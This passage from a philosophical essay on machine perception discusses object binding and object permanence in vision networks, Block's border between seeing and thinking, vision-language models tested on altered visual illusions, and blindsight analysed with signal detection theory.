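Other networks have given different results. Biscione and Bowers cite a 2021 study in which Kim and colleagues (not the team that retested texture bias) found that several networks trained on ImageNet tended to complete shapes from fragments of their edges. They also mention that Lotter and colleagues found responses to illusory contours in PredNet, which learns to predict the next frame of a video, and that Pang and colleagues found them in a network with added feedback connections. AlexNet has no feedback connections, so its result is weak evidence about networks of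 other designs.

Illusory edges matter here because Baker and colleagues cite evidence that people complete partly hidden objects by the same process that produces these edges. A classifier can fail to recognize an object when too much of it is hidden. VGG-19 gave "lion" a score of 0.777 for a photograph of a lion behind thin cage bars. After the researchers added four wider bars, the score fell to 0.002 and "lion" dropped to 75th place.

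This failure doesn't prove that VGG-19 cannot complete shapes. Success wouldn't have proved that it can, either, since a mane may be enough to identify a lion. Psychologists have a better test for people, in which they show a partly covered disc and then ask whether two other shapes are identical. People respond faster when the two shapes match the whole disc than when they match its visible fragment. One could test a network similarly by measuring whether its activations for the partly covered disc are closer to those for a whole disc or for a disc with a piece missing.

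### Objects that are out of sight

Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, treat the completion of hidden parts as one step in a longer process that makes human vision less dependent on its immediate input. The visual system first groups features into tentative objects, but this grouping depends on the retinal image and changes whenever the eyes move. The system then selects a few of these tentative objects and keeps a temporary record of each, which psychologists call an object file. The record continues to refer to the same object as it moves and can persist while the object is hidden.

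Pylyshyn's rival theory holds that vision tracks things with indexes, which point to them like fingers but contain no information about them. Either theory would explain a famous example from Kahneman and colleagues. People in a film take something in the sky for a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but the word "it" refers to the same thing throughout. In a classifier, the scores for "bird" and "plane" could rise and fall in turn, but nothing would mark the two labels as successive descriptions of one thing.

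In some of the experiments that support object files, people follow several identical moving shapes at once. They can usually follow three or four, even when the shapes pass behind something, and up to eight if the shapes move slowly. If a shape goes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, people may still see a single thing that has changed. When all the shapes suddenly vanish, people can report where the shapes were and which way they were moving, but often not what they looked like.

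Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that recognition networks have nothing like this. Standard convolutional classifiers process each frame of a video separately, so a frame in which a ball was visible cannot affect how the network processes the next one. They also claim that these networks represent "stuff", meaning textures and materials, rather than individual objects. The lack of memory follows from the networks' design, but the claim about stuff concerns what they learn, so experiments could disprove it even for a network that processes one picture at a time.

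Perception may not require keeping track of what is hidden. When a ball goes behind a screen, you stop seeing it, and your record of it may belong to memory. But when it comes out, you see it as the same ball, and this seems to be part of how things look.

### Which parts of a picture belong together

Vision transformers provide evidence against the claim about stuff. These networks cut a picture into small square patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Every layer updates each list using the others, and the network uses the lists to compute how much one patch influences another. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether two patches belonged to the same object from the patches' lists.

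A probe that scores each patch separately and adds the scores is badly suited to telling whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose that one number in each patch's list is +1 for patches of one cup and −1 for patches of the other. Two patches of the first cup add up to 2, two of the second add up to −2, and one of each adds up to 0, so no single cutoff on the sum separates mixed pairs from matching ones. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for either matching pair and −1 for a mixed pair, which does separate them. Probes that multiplied the lists did much better than probes that only added.

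DINOv2-Large, which learns without labels from altered versions of the same pictures, scored highest, at 90.2%. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2% and one trained on pictures with captions 82.9%, but one trained to fill in missing pixels reached only 76.3%. The last figure fits the earlier suspicion that training a network to fill in pixels does little to make it represent things beyond the picture.

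Li and colleagues also intervened on DINOv2 by randomly swapping, between patches, the part of the activations that the probe had used. A standard measure of how well a program could use the activations to outline separate objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the model's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This is some evidence that the model uses the binding information, although the team cautions that it hasn't established a causal link between binding and performance. This interpretation also depends on the probe isolating binding from everything else in the activations.

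For a picture of three red cars and a red boat, the probe kept each car separate in the middle layers, but in later layers it increasingly classified patches from different cars as parts of one object. So the information about which car is which weakens toward the network's output.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined the same kind of signal more closely. In DINOv3, a later model, a probe assigned two patches of one large object a 0.74 probability of belonging together when they were less than three patches apart, but only 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, and the size of the decline depended on the probe. Singal puts more weight on the connection that remains at long distances, which seems to depend on the kind of object rather than the individual object. The probes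 were 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to classify patches from two different objects as separate if the objects were of the same kind. The gap was only 5 to 6 points when the patches' activations were simply compared for similarity.

An object file for a cup should connect its rim to its base, whatever the cup's size, and leave out the cup beside it. The signal in these transformers does both imperfectly, and it is weaker when there are two cups, which is the case that matters for "that cup". But Singal found that occlusion had no effect on the signal once he controlled for the size of the objects, and in one of Li and colleagues' pictures the probe connected separated parts of a partly hidden deer. So it is no longer accurate to say that recognition networks represent only stuff. However, these models process still pictures, and the results do not affect the argument about hidden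 objects.

### A ball that disappears

Video models are a better test of that argument. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns the visible parts of a clip into activations, and a predictor, which estimates the activations for the hidden parts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, made pairs of short animations in which a ball rolls along a row. In one it keeps rolling, and in the other it vanishes. They hid the row from the moment the two clips diverged, so the model received the same input either way. They then checked whether its prediction was closer to the encoder's activations for the clip with the ball or the one without it.

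At the first hidden step, the prediction of one large version of the model was closer to "ball" in 92% of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it was closer in none. Predictions for a stationary ball did better, averaging 41% from half a second onwards, but copying the last visible activations would have scored 97%. The prediction still contained a faint trace of the ball, too weak to decide the comparison. The result also depends on how much of the rest of the picture is visible. With 90% of it hidden, as in the model's original training, this version kept predicting the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though two other versions did not.

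The encoder retained more information than the predictor used. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, a probe could detect from the encoder's activations for the box whether the ball was inside, with at least 91% accuracy. The same kind of probe found the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was visible, so its success is not quite memory.

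Cosmos, a model that predicts the next piece of a video from what came before, predicted that a ball would reappear from a box that had stayed still for two seconds, but not from a box that had carried the ball along.

As released, these models therefore don't answer Peters and Kriegeskorte, but further training can change the result. Continued training on ordinary video let one version of V-JEPA 2 keep track of a moving ball for between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds. Another version predicted the ball inside a moving box every time after only 3,000 training steps on animated boxes.

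It is less clear that such training produces anything like an object file. In a related experiment with film of real hands, a predictor learned to expect a coin in any reopened hand that had held one, even if the coin had been taken away before the hand closed. It had learned a rule about hands and coins rather than tracking the particular coin, which would have required registering its removal. Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, eliminated the mistake, but the test used only a dozen filmed events. All the results for the ball come from simple animations, and Xie and Alanwar did not test models with a built-in memory.

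### What likeness to people shows

Training on the animated boxes also raised V-JEPA 2's score on a benchmark of intuitive physics from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without closed boxes raised the score just as much, even though it did not teach the model to keep a ball in a box. Bowers and colleagues think comparisons between networks and brains have the same kind of problem.

Bowers and colleagues mainly criticise Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict behaviour and recorded brain activity. Many researchers cite such results when they call neural networks the best current models of how primates recognise objects. Bowers and colleagues object that good prediction doesn't require a shared mechanism, since a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one.

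They support this with an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, which used another common measure of similarity, one that compares the distances between responses. If two cars produce similar responses in a monkey's brain, and a car and a fruit produce very different ones, a network scores highly when its activations show the same pattern. Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on pictures with added patches of pixels whose position indicated the category. When they arranged the patches so that the distances between them mirrored those in the monkeys' responses, this network scored as highly as networks trained on normal photographs.

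Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs without anyone arranging it, so a network that responds to texture might predict the activity of a brain that responds to shape. This answers a defender of the rankings who could object that the match was contrived because the experimenters had to put the patches in the right places. The rankings also rest on limited data. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, the ranking for one high-level visual area used five studies of three monkeys in total. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from the first visual area and 0.245 on another. Even untrained networks often predict brain activity fairly well.

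Another reply is that "best" is comparative. The researchers who use it usually admit that networks are far from perfect models, and the rival models from psychology typically can't identify objects in photographs. Bowers and colleagues answer that considering only models that take photographs as input excludes psychological theories that explain much more about human vision. One of their examples is uncrowding, which standard networks don't show. People find it harder to judge which of two short lines is further left when a square surrounds the lines, but adding more squares makes the task easier again, apparently because the squares form a group of their own.

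Better networks may represent objects. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on much larger collections of pictures make errors more like people's. But the gap was still wide when they wrote. For pictures reduced to their edges, the agreement between people's errors and those of the ten top-ranked models was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

This dispute is about whether networks are good models of human vision, and a system could perceive without being one. Some birds see colour contrasts that people can't, yet both birds and people perceive. Likeness to people matters mainly as indirect evidence, since people perceive and a network that worked the same way presumably would too. The clock example weakens that argument, but it gives no reason to think that a network that works differently fails to perceive.

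So a missing human effect counts against a network only if the effect is a sign of something that perception requires. The Thatcher effect surely isn't such a sign, and an animal that didn't see illusory edges could still pick out objects by their movement or distance. A failure of binding matters more if perception must be of particular things, because a system that can't represent two cups separately can't be right or wrong about either of them. But that requirement may be too strong. Someone looking at a cloudless sky sees blue without picking out any blue object, and a network that registered colours and textures at places, but never objects, might perceive in a similarly limited way.

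## Vision-language models: perceiving or judging?

Someone who looks at a cloudless sky may see blue and also judge that it won't rain. Both states represent something and can be wrong, but only the seeing is perceptual. Given a photograph of the same sky, a vision-language model can write "The sky is blue, so it won't rain". We can't tell from this sentence whether any internal state that produced it is more like seeing than judging. To find out, we need to know what makes a representation perceptual.

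### Block on seeing and thinking

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block uses experiments with people to argue that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, whereas thought need not have any of these features.

"Iconic" describes a representation's format, which is the structure of its vehicle. An iconic representation has to change by degrees as the thing it represents changes by degrees, and relations between things have to correspond to relations between their representations. It doesn't have to look like a picture. In a thermometer, for example, the column's height at 20 degrees is halfway between its heights at 10 and 30. The written words "ten", "twenty" and "thirty" have no such order in their shapes.

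For Block, a concept is an element of a representation that is used in reasoning, deciding and similar activities. A state is nonconceptual if no concept helps determine its content, even if the person has a suitable concept. Some people with brain damage can't name colours or choose the right crayon for a drawing of a banana, yet their eyes still move to a yellow disc on a background of another colour. So people can lose their colour concepts and still see colours. Babies see colours by six months, but until about eleven months they show no sign of reasoning with them, although they can already reason with size and shape.

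A propositional representation can serve as a premise or a conclusion, so it can combine with "not", "or" and "if". Block denies that what we see can have these forms. You can see a tomato as red, which implies that it isn't blue, but you can't see it as simply not blue. Purple looks like something between red and blue, not "red or blue". Block supports the point about "not" with visual search experiments. A circle with a line through it stands out among plain circles, however many there are, but a plain circle doesn't stand out among circles with lines. An orange thing is easy to find among red ones, but a red thing is harder to find among orange ones. The usual explanation is that vision registers the yellow in the orange but not the absence of yellow in the red.

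Psychologists call this effect "pop-out". In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross lists it among four signs of perception that Block relies on. The others are adaptation (a weaker response after long exposure), rivalry (alternation between two ways of seeing the same thing) and illusory contours. The three deeper features are supposed to explain why these signs occur together.

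Block thinks that perception can represent some categories, as well as colours and shapes, without using concepts. For example, he thinks that we see faces as faces, partly because a face pops out among other things. But recognising something by sight doesn't always mean seeing it as that kind of thing. Block can recognise a pipe wrench, but he thinks that he is making a judgement about what he sees, not seeing it *as* a pipe wrench.

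Hill objects in *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024) that a great deal of thought is iconic too. Beck makes a similar objection in *Between Perception and Thought* and proposes that dependence on a stimulus distinguishes perception from thought. Someone in the dark, for example, can think about a tomato but can't see it. Block can allow that some thought uses images, and he says that his three features are not sufficient for perception, because hallucinations share them. Finding the features in a machine would therefore not be enough to show that it perceives. A thermometer's column is iconic and involves no concepts or propositions, but a thermometer doesn't perceive the temperature.

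### Concepts as part of seeing

In *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, Berger and Rosenthal (2025) think that ordinary concepts are often part of perceiving. On their account, we see colours, shapes and other simple properties through mental qualities. A mental quality is whatever property of a mental state lets whoever is in that state tell a stimulus from similar ones, such as one shade of red from the next. They identify each quality by its place in a space of such differences rather than by how it feels, and hold that it represents the property it helps to discriminate. Seeing a tomato *as a tomato* also requires a concept, of the same kind we use to think about tomatoes.

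A common objection is that if perception involved concepts, it should respond to beliefs, yet a pile of laundry in a dark bedroom may go on looking like a horse even if you know there is no horse in the room. Berger and Rosenthal reply that the qualities depend heavily on the senses, so they persist and keep prompting the concept "horse". The qualities also explain why we never see anything as "not blue", because they represent as single words do, not as sentences, and this restricts the concepts that accompany them in perception.

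The babies may see colours by means of qualities alone, or they may have colour concepts but lack the attention needed to follow colours from moment to moment. The second suggestion would need a limit specific to colour, since the same babies can use shape and size. Berger and Rosenthal also complain that "iconic" is little more than an analogy with pictures. This seems unfair to Block, who gives a definition, but they are right that theorists disagree about what the word means.

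Cermeño-Aínsa (2024), in *What Is It Like to Be in a Pure Perceptual State?*, doubts that any state is purely perceptual, in the sense of being nonconceptual, iconic and distinctive in how it feels. In one experiment, people could categorise pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds, though a replication put the figure at 53 milliseconds. In another, people sometimes categorised an object as quickly as they noticed that anything was there. So there may be no stage at which people have registered only colours and shapes. Introspection doesn't reveal such a stage either. When Cermeño-Aínsa tries to attend only to the green of a forest, he can't separate it from the forest.

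These results count against Block only if categorising always involves a concept. Cermeño-Aínsa equates categorising with applying a concept, while Block thinks perception has its own categories. Even if seeing and conceiving always occur together in people, they could still be different.

### A classifier, layer by layer

The stages that are hard to isolate in people are easy to separate in a classifier without feedback, such as ResNet-50. Researchers can stop the program after a given layer and read activations that no later layer has affected.

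The early maps are iconic. If an edge in the picture moves to the right, the high activations in the map move to the right as well, and if the difference in brightness halves, so does the activation of a unit like the small filter. The layout gets coarser as the program goes on. By the last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 has reduced a picture 224 pixels square to maps of 7 × 7 positions. It then replaces each map with its average. With maps of only four positions, the effect would be:

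```
map             average
0   0   6   0     1.5
6   0   0   0     1.5
```

The label scores depend only on these averages, so they contain almost no information about where anything is. But layout is only one kind of iconic structure. If someone changes a picture of a tomato into a picture of an apple in small steps, the "tomato" score will probably fall gradually while the "apple" score rises. So the scores may still be iconic in Block's sense, although they are no longer picture-like. The top label is different because it switches from "tomato" to "apple" at a single point.

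Block's other two marks don't separate the layers. A classifier doesn't reason, so on his account none of its states, including the scores, is conceptual or propositional. He likewise thinks that solitary wasps have no concepts, although they perceive. The wording of the labels doesn't change this. Engineers could name a program's two labels "tomato" and "not a tomato", but the negation in the second name wouldn't affect the activations.

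We could therefore draw the border between perception and judgment where the program averages its maps, where it picks a single label, or outside the program, where a person starts to reason from the label. Block's emphasis on reasoning favours the last option. So does Beck's proposal, since every activation in a classifier depends on the picture it is processing. But that border puts a score for "pipe wrench" on the same side as a score for "face", although Block thinks people see only one of these categories. A classifier with both labels would compute the two scores the same way. The signs that separate such cases in people are of limited use here, because a classifier with fixed weights processes each picture afresh, so it can't adapt or alternate between interpretations. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, a review of Block's book, treats it as an open question whether his signs of perception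 extend to artificial systems.

Berger and Rosenthal would say that seeing a dog as a dog requires being able to draw inferences from what one sees, such as that there is a mammal nearby. A classifier may give high scores to both "dog" and "mammal", but it computes each from the picture and doesn't infer one from the other. Its activations might still play the role of mental qualities, as in DeepCC, which could tell 1,600 colours apart. On this account, a classifier might perceive colours but could not see a tomato as a tomato. Even the claim about colours assumes that the classifier's states are mental, which nobody has to argue for in the case of people.

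### How a language model reads a picture

A vision-language model can draw the conclusion about the mammal. It usually consists of an image encoder and a language model. The encoder is often a vision transformer like DINOv2. If it cuts a picture 224 pixels square into patches 14 pixels square, it gets 16 × 16 = 256 patches of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers each. The encoder multiplies each patch's numbers by learned weights to get a new list, called a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and then updates the vectors layer by layer.

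The language model also works on vectors, one for each word or part of a word in its input. A small network called a connector converts the patch vectors to the same length, and the program puts them alongside the vectors for the question. The language model receives something like 256 unfamiliar words together with "Which line is longer?" It scores every possible next word, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training on pictures with captions, questions and answers adjusts the connector, and often the other two parts too.

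In this design, the encoder produces the same vectors for a given image whatever the question is. Each vector belongs to a patch of the image, so together they keep its layout. The language model's reply, however, can contain logical words such as "not", "or" and "if". One could therefore put Block's border between the encoder and the language model.

Block makes concepts depend on use. He considers whether a wasp's perceptual states would count as conceptual because they *could* serve in reasoning if someone added the machinery for it. He answers that talk of adding such machinery makes little sense for a wasp's brain, though it can make sense for a system built from separate modules, like a computer. Engineers do something like this when they connect a trained encoder to a language model. But connecting them doesn't settle whether the encoder's vectors become premises or only cause the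 language model to form premises of its own. Block makes a similar distinction about people when he says that seeing a cookie might be the ground of a reason for reaching out rather than the reason itself.

### Famous illusions with the answer changed

Either part of the model can cause a wrong answer. The encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for two different pictures, or the language model may fail to use a difference in the vectors. Famous illusions are useful for investigating this because the training text contains their solutions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because large discs surround one and small discs surround the other. If a model outputs "equal", it may have compared the two discs, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated what people write about it.

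Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this with 27 illusions. (They are not the team behind ConstancyBench.) They altered each figure so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making one of the central discs really larger. They also made plain versions of the original and altered figures, without the elements that cause the illusion. They asked whether the two things were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted a model as right only if it answered both questions correctly. These are the percentages for four of the 15 models:

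| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original, plain | Altered, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 |

GPT-5 nearly always gave the textbook answer, even when it was false. Altering the images lowered its accuracy by 87 percentage points on the illusions but only 44 on the plain versions, so the famous figure made the difference much harder for it to report. Many models still failed when the alteration was strong enough for people to notice it about 95% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrode the picture in GPT-5, while the two competed in Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, which they take as a sign that it relied on the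 picture. But a model that compared the discs successfully should have done well on both.

Memory doesn't easily explain why GPT-5's accuracy on the plain versions fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations got stronger, since larger differences should be easier to see. Something else must also have been causing errors.

Sun and colleagues suspect that limits in visual processing explain the errors of the Qwen2.5 models, which also did badly on the plain versions. But when they plotted the vectors that Qwen2.5-VL-72B produced for the altered pictures, those for different strengths of alteration were clearly separate. So the vectors reflected something that varied with the alteration, even though the model's answers were usually wrong. This may not have been relative size, since a larger disc, for example, also darkens more of the picture, and that alone could separate the vectors.

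The researchers also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy for altered figures by 64 percentage points but lowered its accuracy for the originals by 84 points. The researchers take the gain to show that GPT-5 could see the difference after all. But the instruction may simply have made it answer "different" more often, which would have produced both changes without any better use of the picture.

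These models date from 2025, but *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), which describes a competition entry, also reports that models keep to their original answer when the sizes really differ. To counter this, the entry weakens or removes the surrounding elements in the picture before the model receives it.

### Looking longer and being longer

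*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, a line with fins that open outwards looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back. Some drawings of this illusion showed the usual arrangement, some swapped the fins between the lines, and some left them out. The models gave 460,800 answers in all, some after written reasoning and some without it.

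Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was *actually* longer. The illusory answers returned when the question was which line *looked* longer, even if the prompt had already stated that the lines were equal. In that case, Sonnet with reasoning gave the illusory answer 87% of the time. This resembles how the illusion persists for people who have measured the lines.

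The prompt's wording, "Even so, which line looks longer?", encourages a model to name one of the lines. Watanabe therefore counted, among the answers that named a line, how many named the one that looks longer to people. A model that always answered "top" would score 50%, because swapping the fins makes the bottom line look longer instead. When the prompt stated the truth, Sonnet with reasoning scored 85% on average and 100% on the Müller-Lyer drawings, while Haiku without reasoning scored 55% on average. When the prompt falsely stated that the other line was slightly longer, Sonnet's answers mostly matched this claim for drawings without fins, but not for the illusions.

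The models' answers also depended partly on recognising the illusions. When the missing wedges in the Kanizsa figure faced outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one between 90% and 100% of the time. Watanabe also altered two patterns that normally seem to move or shimmer, removing the cause of the effect, and the models still reported the effect. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and its usual answer before the models replied.

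The results for swapped fins are better evidence that the answers depend on the picture, but they don't show that Sonnet represents one line as longer. It could have learned that people say the line with the outward fins looks longer. It could then answer correctly for new drawings by registering only which line has those fins. Given Jackson's distinction between uses of "looks", Sonnet's answer might mean that the line looks the way longer lines look to people, which could be true even if the speaker doesn't have the illusion. Watanabe says that his data can't distinguish a human-like illusion from learned descriptions of one.

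Sonnet's answers about actual length also don't show that it compared the lines. Sonnet nearly always picked the longer line when Watanabe made one 10% longer, but those drawings had no fins. For the illusions, the correct answer was always "same", which is also the textbook answer that misled GPT-5. To show that it compared the lines, Sonnet would have to answer correctly about a Müller-Lyer figure with lines of different lengths, and the experiment didn't include any. The experiment also tested models from only one developer, so we can't infer from it how the year's other strong models would perform.

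If a model's answers change reliably with the picture while the text stays the same, information about the change must have passed through the encoder, because there is no other route. But the encoder's state may contain information about the change even when the answers stay the same. Either way, we can't tell from the answers whether that state represents length or only something correlated with it.

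Researchers could test this in a model with public weights by training a probe to read the relative length of two plain lines from the encoder's vectors, then applying it to the Müller-Lyer figure. If the probe misread the equal lines in the same way people do, the illusion would already be present before the language model contributed anything. If it read them as equal, "looks longer" would more probably be a phrase the language model had learned to produce. The researchers would also have to change the vectors along the direction the probe found and check whether the model's answers about length changed too.

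## Blindsight: whether perception needs consciousness

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 outputs that one line looks longer than another, it is unclear whether the lines look any way to the model. People with blindsight raise the opposite problem, because they respond correctly to things they deny seeing. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and they report being blind in part of the visual field. But when an experimenter makes them guess where something is in that part, or which way it is moving, they often do far better than chance. If this is perception without consciousness, a perceptual state need not be conscious.

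The most studied patient, known as GY, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain in a traffic accident at the age of eight. That area serves the right half of the visual field. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, describes an experiment by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz in which a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals and GY had to choose which. At two places on his blind side he was right 98 and 97 times out of 100, when guessing would have given about 50. He reported awareness on 65 and 62 of those trials. So at the first place he made at most two mistakes in the 35 trials where he reported no awareness.

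Persaud and colleagues compared his two sides directly. They used weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side, according to Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*

Most researchers conclude that GY's correct answers don't depend on awareness. Ned Block agrees that unconscious perception exists, although he finds the evidence from people with normal sight more convincing. Ian Phillips doubts that anyone has established this. He suggests in their *Debate on Unconscious Perception* that blindsight patients may have faint experiences that they are too cautious to report, or that the processing may be unconscious but attributable only to a part of the person.

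### How caution can look like blindness

The first possibility comes from signal detection theory. The signal that a flash produces in the nervous system varies from one occasion to the next, and random noise produces some signal even when there is no flash. So anyone who has to say whether there was a flash needs a criterion, which is how strong the signal must be before she says "yes". Her hit rate is how often she says "yes" when there was a flash, and her false-alarm rate is how often she says it when there wasn't. Her sensitivity depends on both, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains:

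```
sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
```

The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Here are two people with the same sensitivity:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced criterion | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Cautious criterion | 16% | 0.13% | −1 − (−3) = 2 |

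The cautious person denies seeing about five flashes out of six, so a doctor who only asked what she saw would think her nearly blind. But if she has to choose which of two intervals contained the flash, she can pick the one with the stronger signal, so her caution no longer matters. Both people will then be right about 92% of the time.

The cautious criterion in this example is two standard deviations above the balanced one. Azzopardi and Cowey measured about the same gap for GY when he had to say whether there was a stimulus, and almost none when he had to choose between intervals. So he is very cautious about his blind side, though how cautious also depends on the question. When Stoerig and Barth told him to press a button if he *saw* something, he pressed it for almost nothing on that side, but when they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded over large parts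 of it.

The range of permitted answers also affects how much awareness patients report. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient known as SL. When she could choose only "seen" or "guessed", she classed many of her answers as guesses. On a four-point scale, some of what she would have called guesses turned out to be weak experiences. Her sensitivity to the orientation of a stimulus was about 2.5 when she reported a weak experience, and Phillips notes that she performed no better than chance when she reported none. We would expect this pattern if all her correct answers depended on a single conscious signal. But Michel and Lau point out that she also reported awareness more than half the time in tasks where she performed at chance, which suggests that her awareness was often of something other than the feature she was asked about.

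### Whether GY's experiences explain his answers

Michel and Lau accept that blindsight patients have some experiences on the blind side, but doubt that the patients use these experiences to answer correctly. Someone might be aware that something has happened, perhaps because her eyes moved, without experiencing which way a line was slanting. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel raises the same objection to experiments on people with normal sight. These people tend to deny seeing a very weak stimulus when they aren't sure, and some studies that correct for this tendency have found little sign of unconscious perception. Michel replies that evidence that someone was conscious of something isn't evidence that she was conscious of the feature she was judging.

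GY has compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and described motion without shape, colour or depth. Phillips thinks that GY has a severely altered kind of conscious vision, in which places stand out from their surroundings without looking any particular colour or shape. Alexander and Cowey's experiments support this. GY could tell a red patch from a blue one 92% of the time, but his score fell to 48%, about chance, when he opened his eyes only after the patch had appeared. When he succeeded, he seems to have detected a sudden change and judged how strongly it stood out. In a similar test with red and green, he said that red gave him a stronger feeling.

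This partly answers Michel and Lau. If red reliably stands out more than green, a person can get nearly every answer right without any experience of colour. It is harder to see how someone could use a difference in strength to judge which way a thing was moving, but GY often reports awareness of motion. The best cases for Michel and Lau are faint, colourless stimuli that are still or slow, because he can perform well with them while reporting no awareness.

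They also rely on a comparison between GY's blind side and his good side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers about the blind side, so he wasn't generally more cautious there. But on that side his bets were a poorer guide to which answers were correct, as if he knew he was doing well overall but not on which trials. Phillips replies that equal accuracy doesn't imply similar vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of a traffic light that she has to stop, just as accurately as a driver who sees that it is red. If what GY experiences on the blind side is strange enough, he may not count it as seeing. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can identify some further difference in what the strange experiences do.

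*Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (Schwitzgebel 2026), a recent reply, questions the value of matching accuracy at all. Michel and Lau think experimenters should hold signal strength constant when they study consciousness. Schwitzgebel compares this with holding bone length constant to study the effects of height. Long bones account for most of a person's height, so holding their length constant would remove most of the variation in height. It would leave only small differences, such as the centimetre or two that people gain overnight as the tissue between their bones expands. If being conscious of something is partly a matter of having a strong signal, then matching accuracy on GY's two sides could similarly remove part of the difference between conscious and unconscious vision.

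Caution alone doesn't easily explain why GY's sensitivity to stimuli that didn't move was higher when he chose which of two intervals contained the stimulus than when he said whether there was one, even after the usual correction for having two intervals to compare. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same pattern in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side, but not when faint stimuli appeared on the animals' unaffected side. Some information seems to be available for choosing between intervals but not for detecting a stimulus.

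Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested instead that GY's criterion may be unstable, an explanation Phillips adopts. Suppose someone with a sensitivity of 2 uses the balanced criterion on half the trials and the cautious one on the rest. Her hit rate will be 50% and her false-alarm rate 8%, so the formula will give a sensitivity of only 1.4. Choosing between intervals doesn't require this kind of criterion, so her measured sensitivity on that task will still be 2. Michel and Lau accept that the criterion may be unstable but think a lack of experience could be the reason, because it is hard to set a standard for something one never experiences.

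Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume all perception is conscious until the evidence forces us to think otherwise. His account of blindsight needs only one signal and a cautious criterion, whereas the usual account adds a second, unconscious signal. Simplicity is a reason to prefer his account while both fit the data, but not a strong one here, because the brain has many pathways from the eye and a second signal would hardly be surprising.

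### Pictures hidden from people with normal sight

Block prefers evidence from continuous flash suppression, in which one eye receives a bright pattern that changes ten times a second and the other receives a still picture. People usually see only the pattern, often for many seconds. When they have to say which picture the other eye received, they do no better than chance, and they are no more confident when right than when wrong.

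In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the hidden picture showed a nude on one side and scrambled pieces of nudes on the other. A striped patch then appeared briefly on one side, and people judged which way it tilted. Attention makes this judgement more accurate, so the experimenters used accuracy to work out where attention had gone. It went towards or away from the nudes roughly in line with people's sexual preferences. For example, heterosexual men's attention usually moved away from nude men. The experimenters excluded anyone who reported a difference between the two sides.

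Phillips accepts that the pictures had an effect but denies that it shows perception *by the person*. On Burge's view, a perceptual state must represent things in the environment objectively, which the constancies achieve, and it must belong to the whole individual. The clearest sign that a state belongs to the individual is that she can use it to decide what to do. The pictures might instead have attracted attention by reflex. People's pupils also respond to erotic pictures in line with their preferences, and that response is involuntary.

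Block thinks that a response which reflects a person's preferences must be hers. He adds that even pupil responses are less automatic than people used to think, since attention and imagery affect them. He and Burge also deny that a state must be available for decisions to belong to the individual. Phillips answers that he claimed only that without such availability we lack a positive reason to attribute the state to the individual. He seems to me right on this point. When someone's mouth waters at food she likes, the response reflects her preferences as well as anything could, but it isn't something she does.

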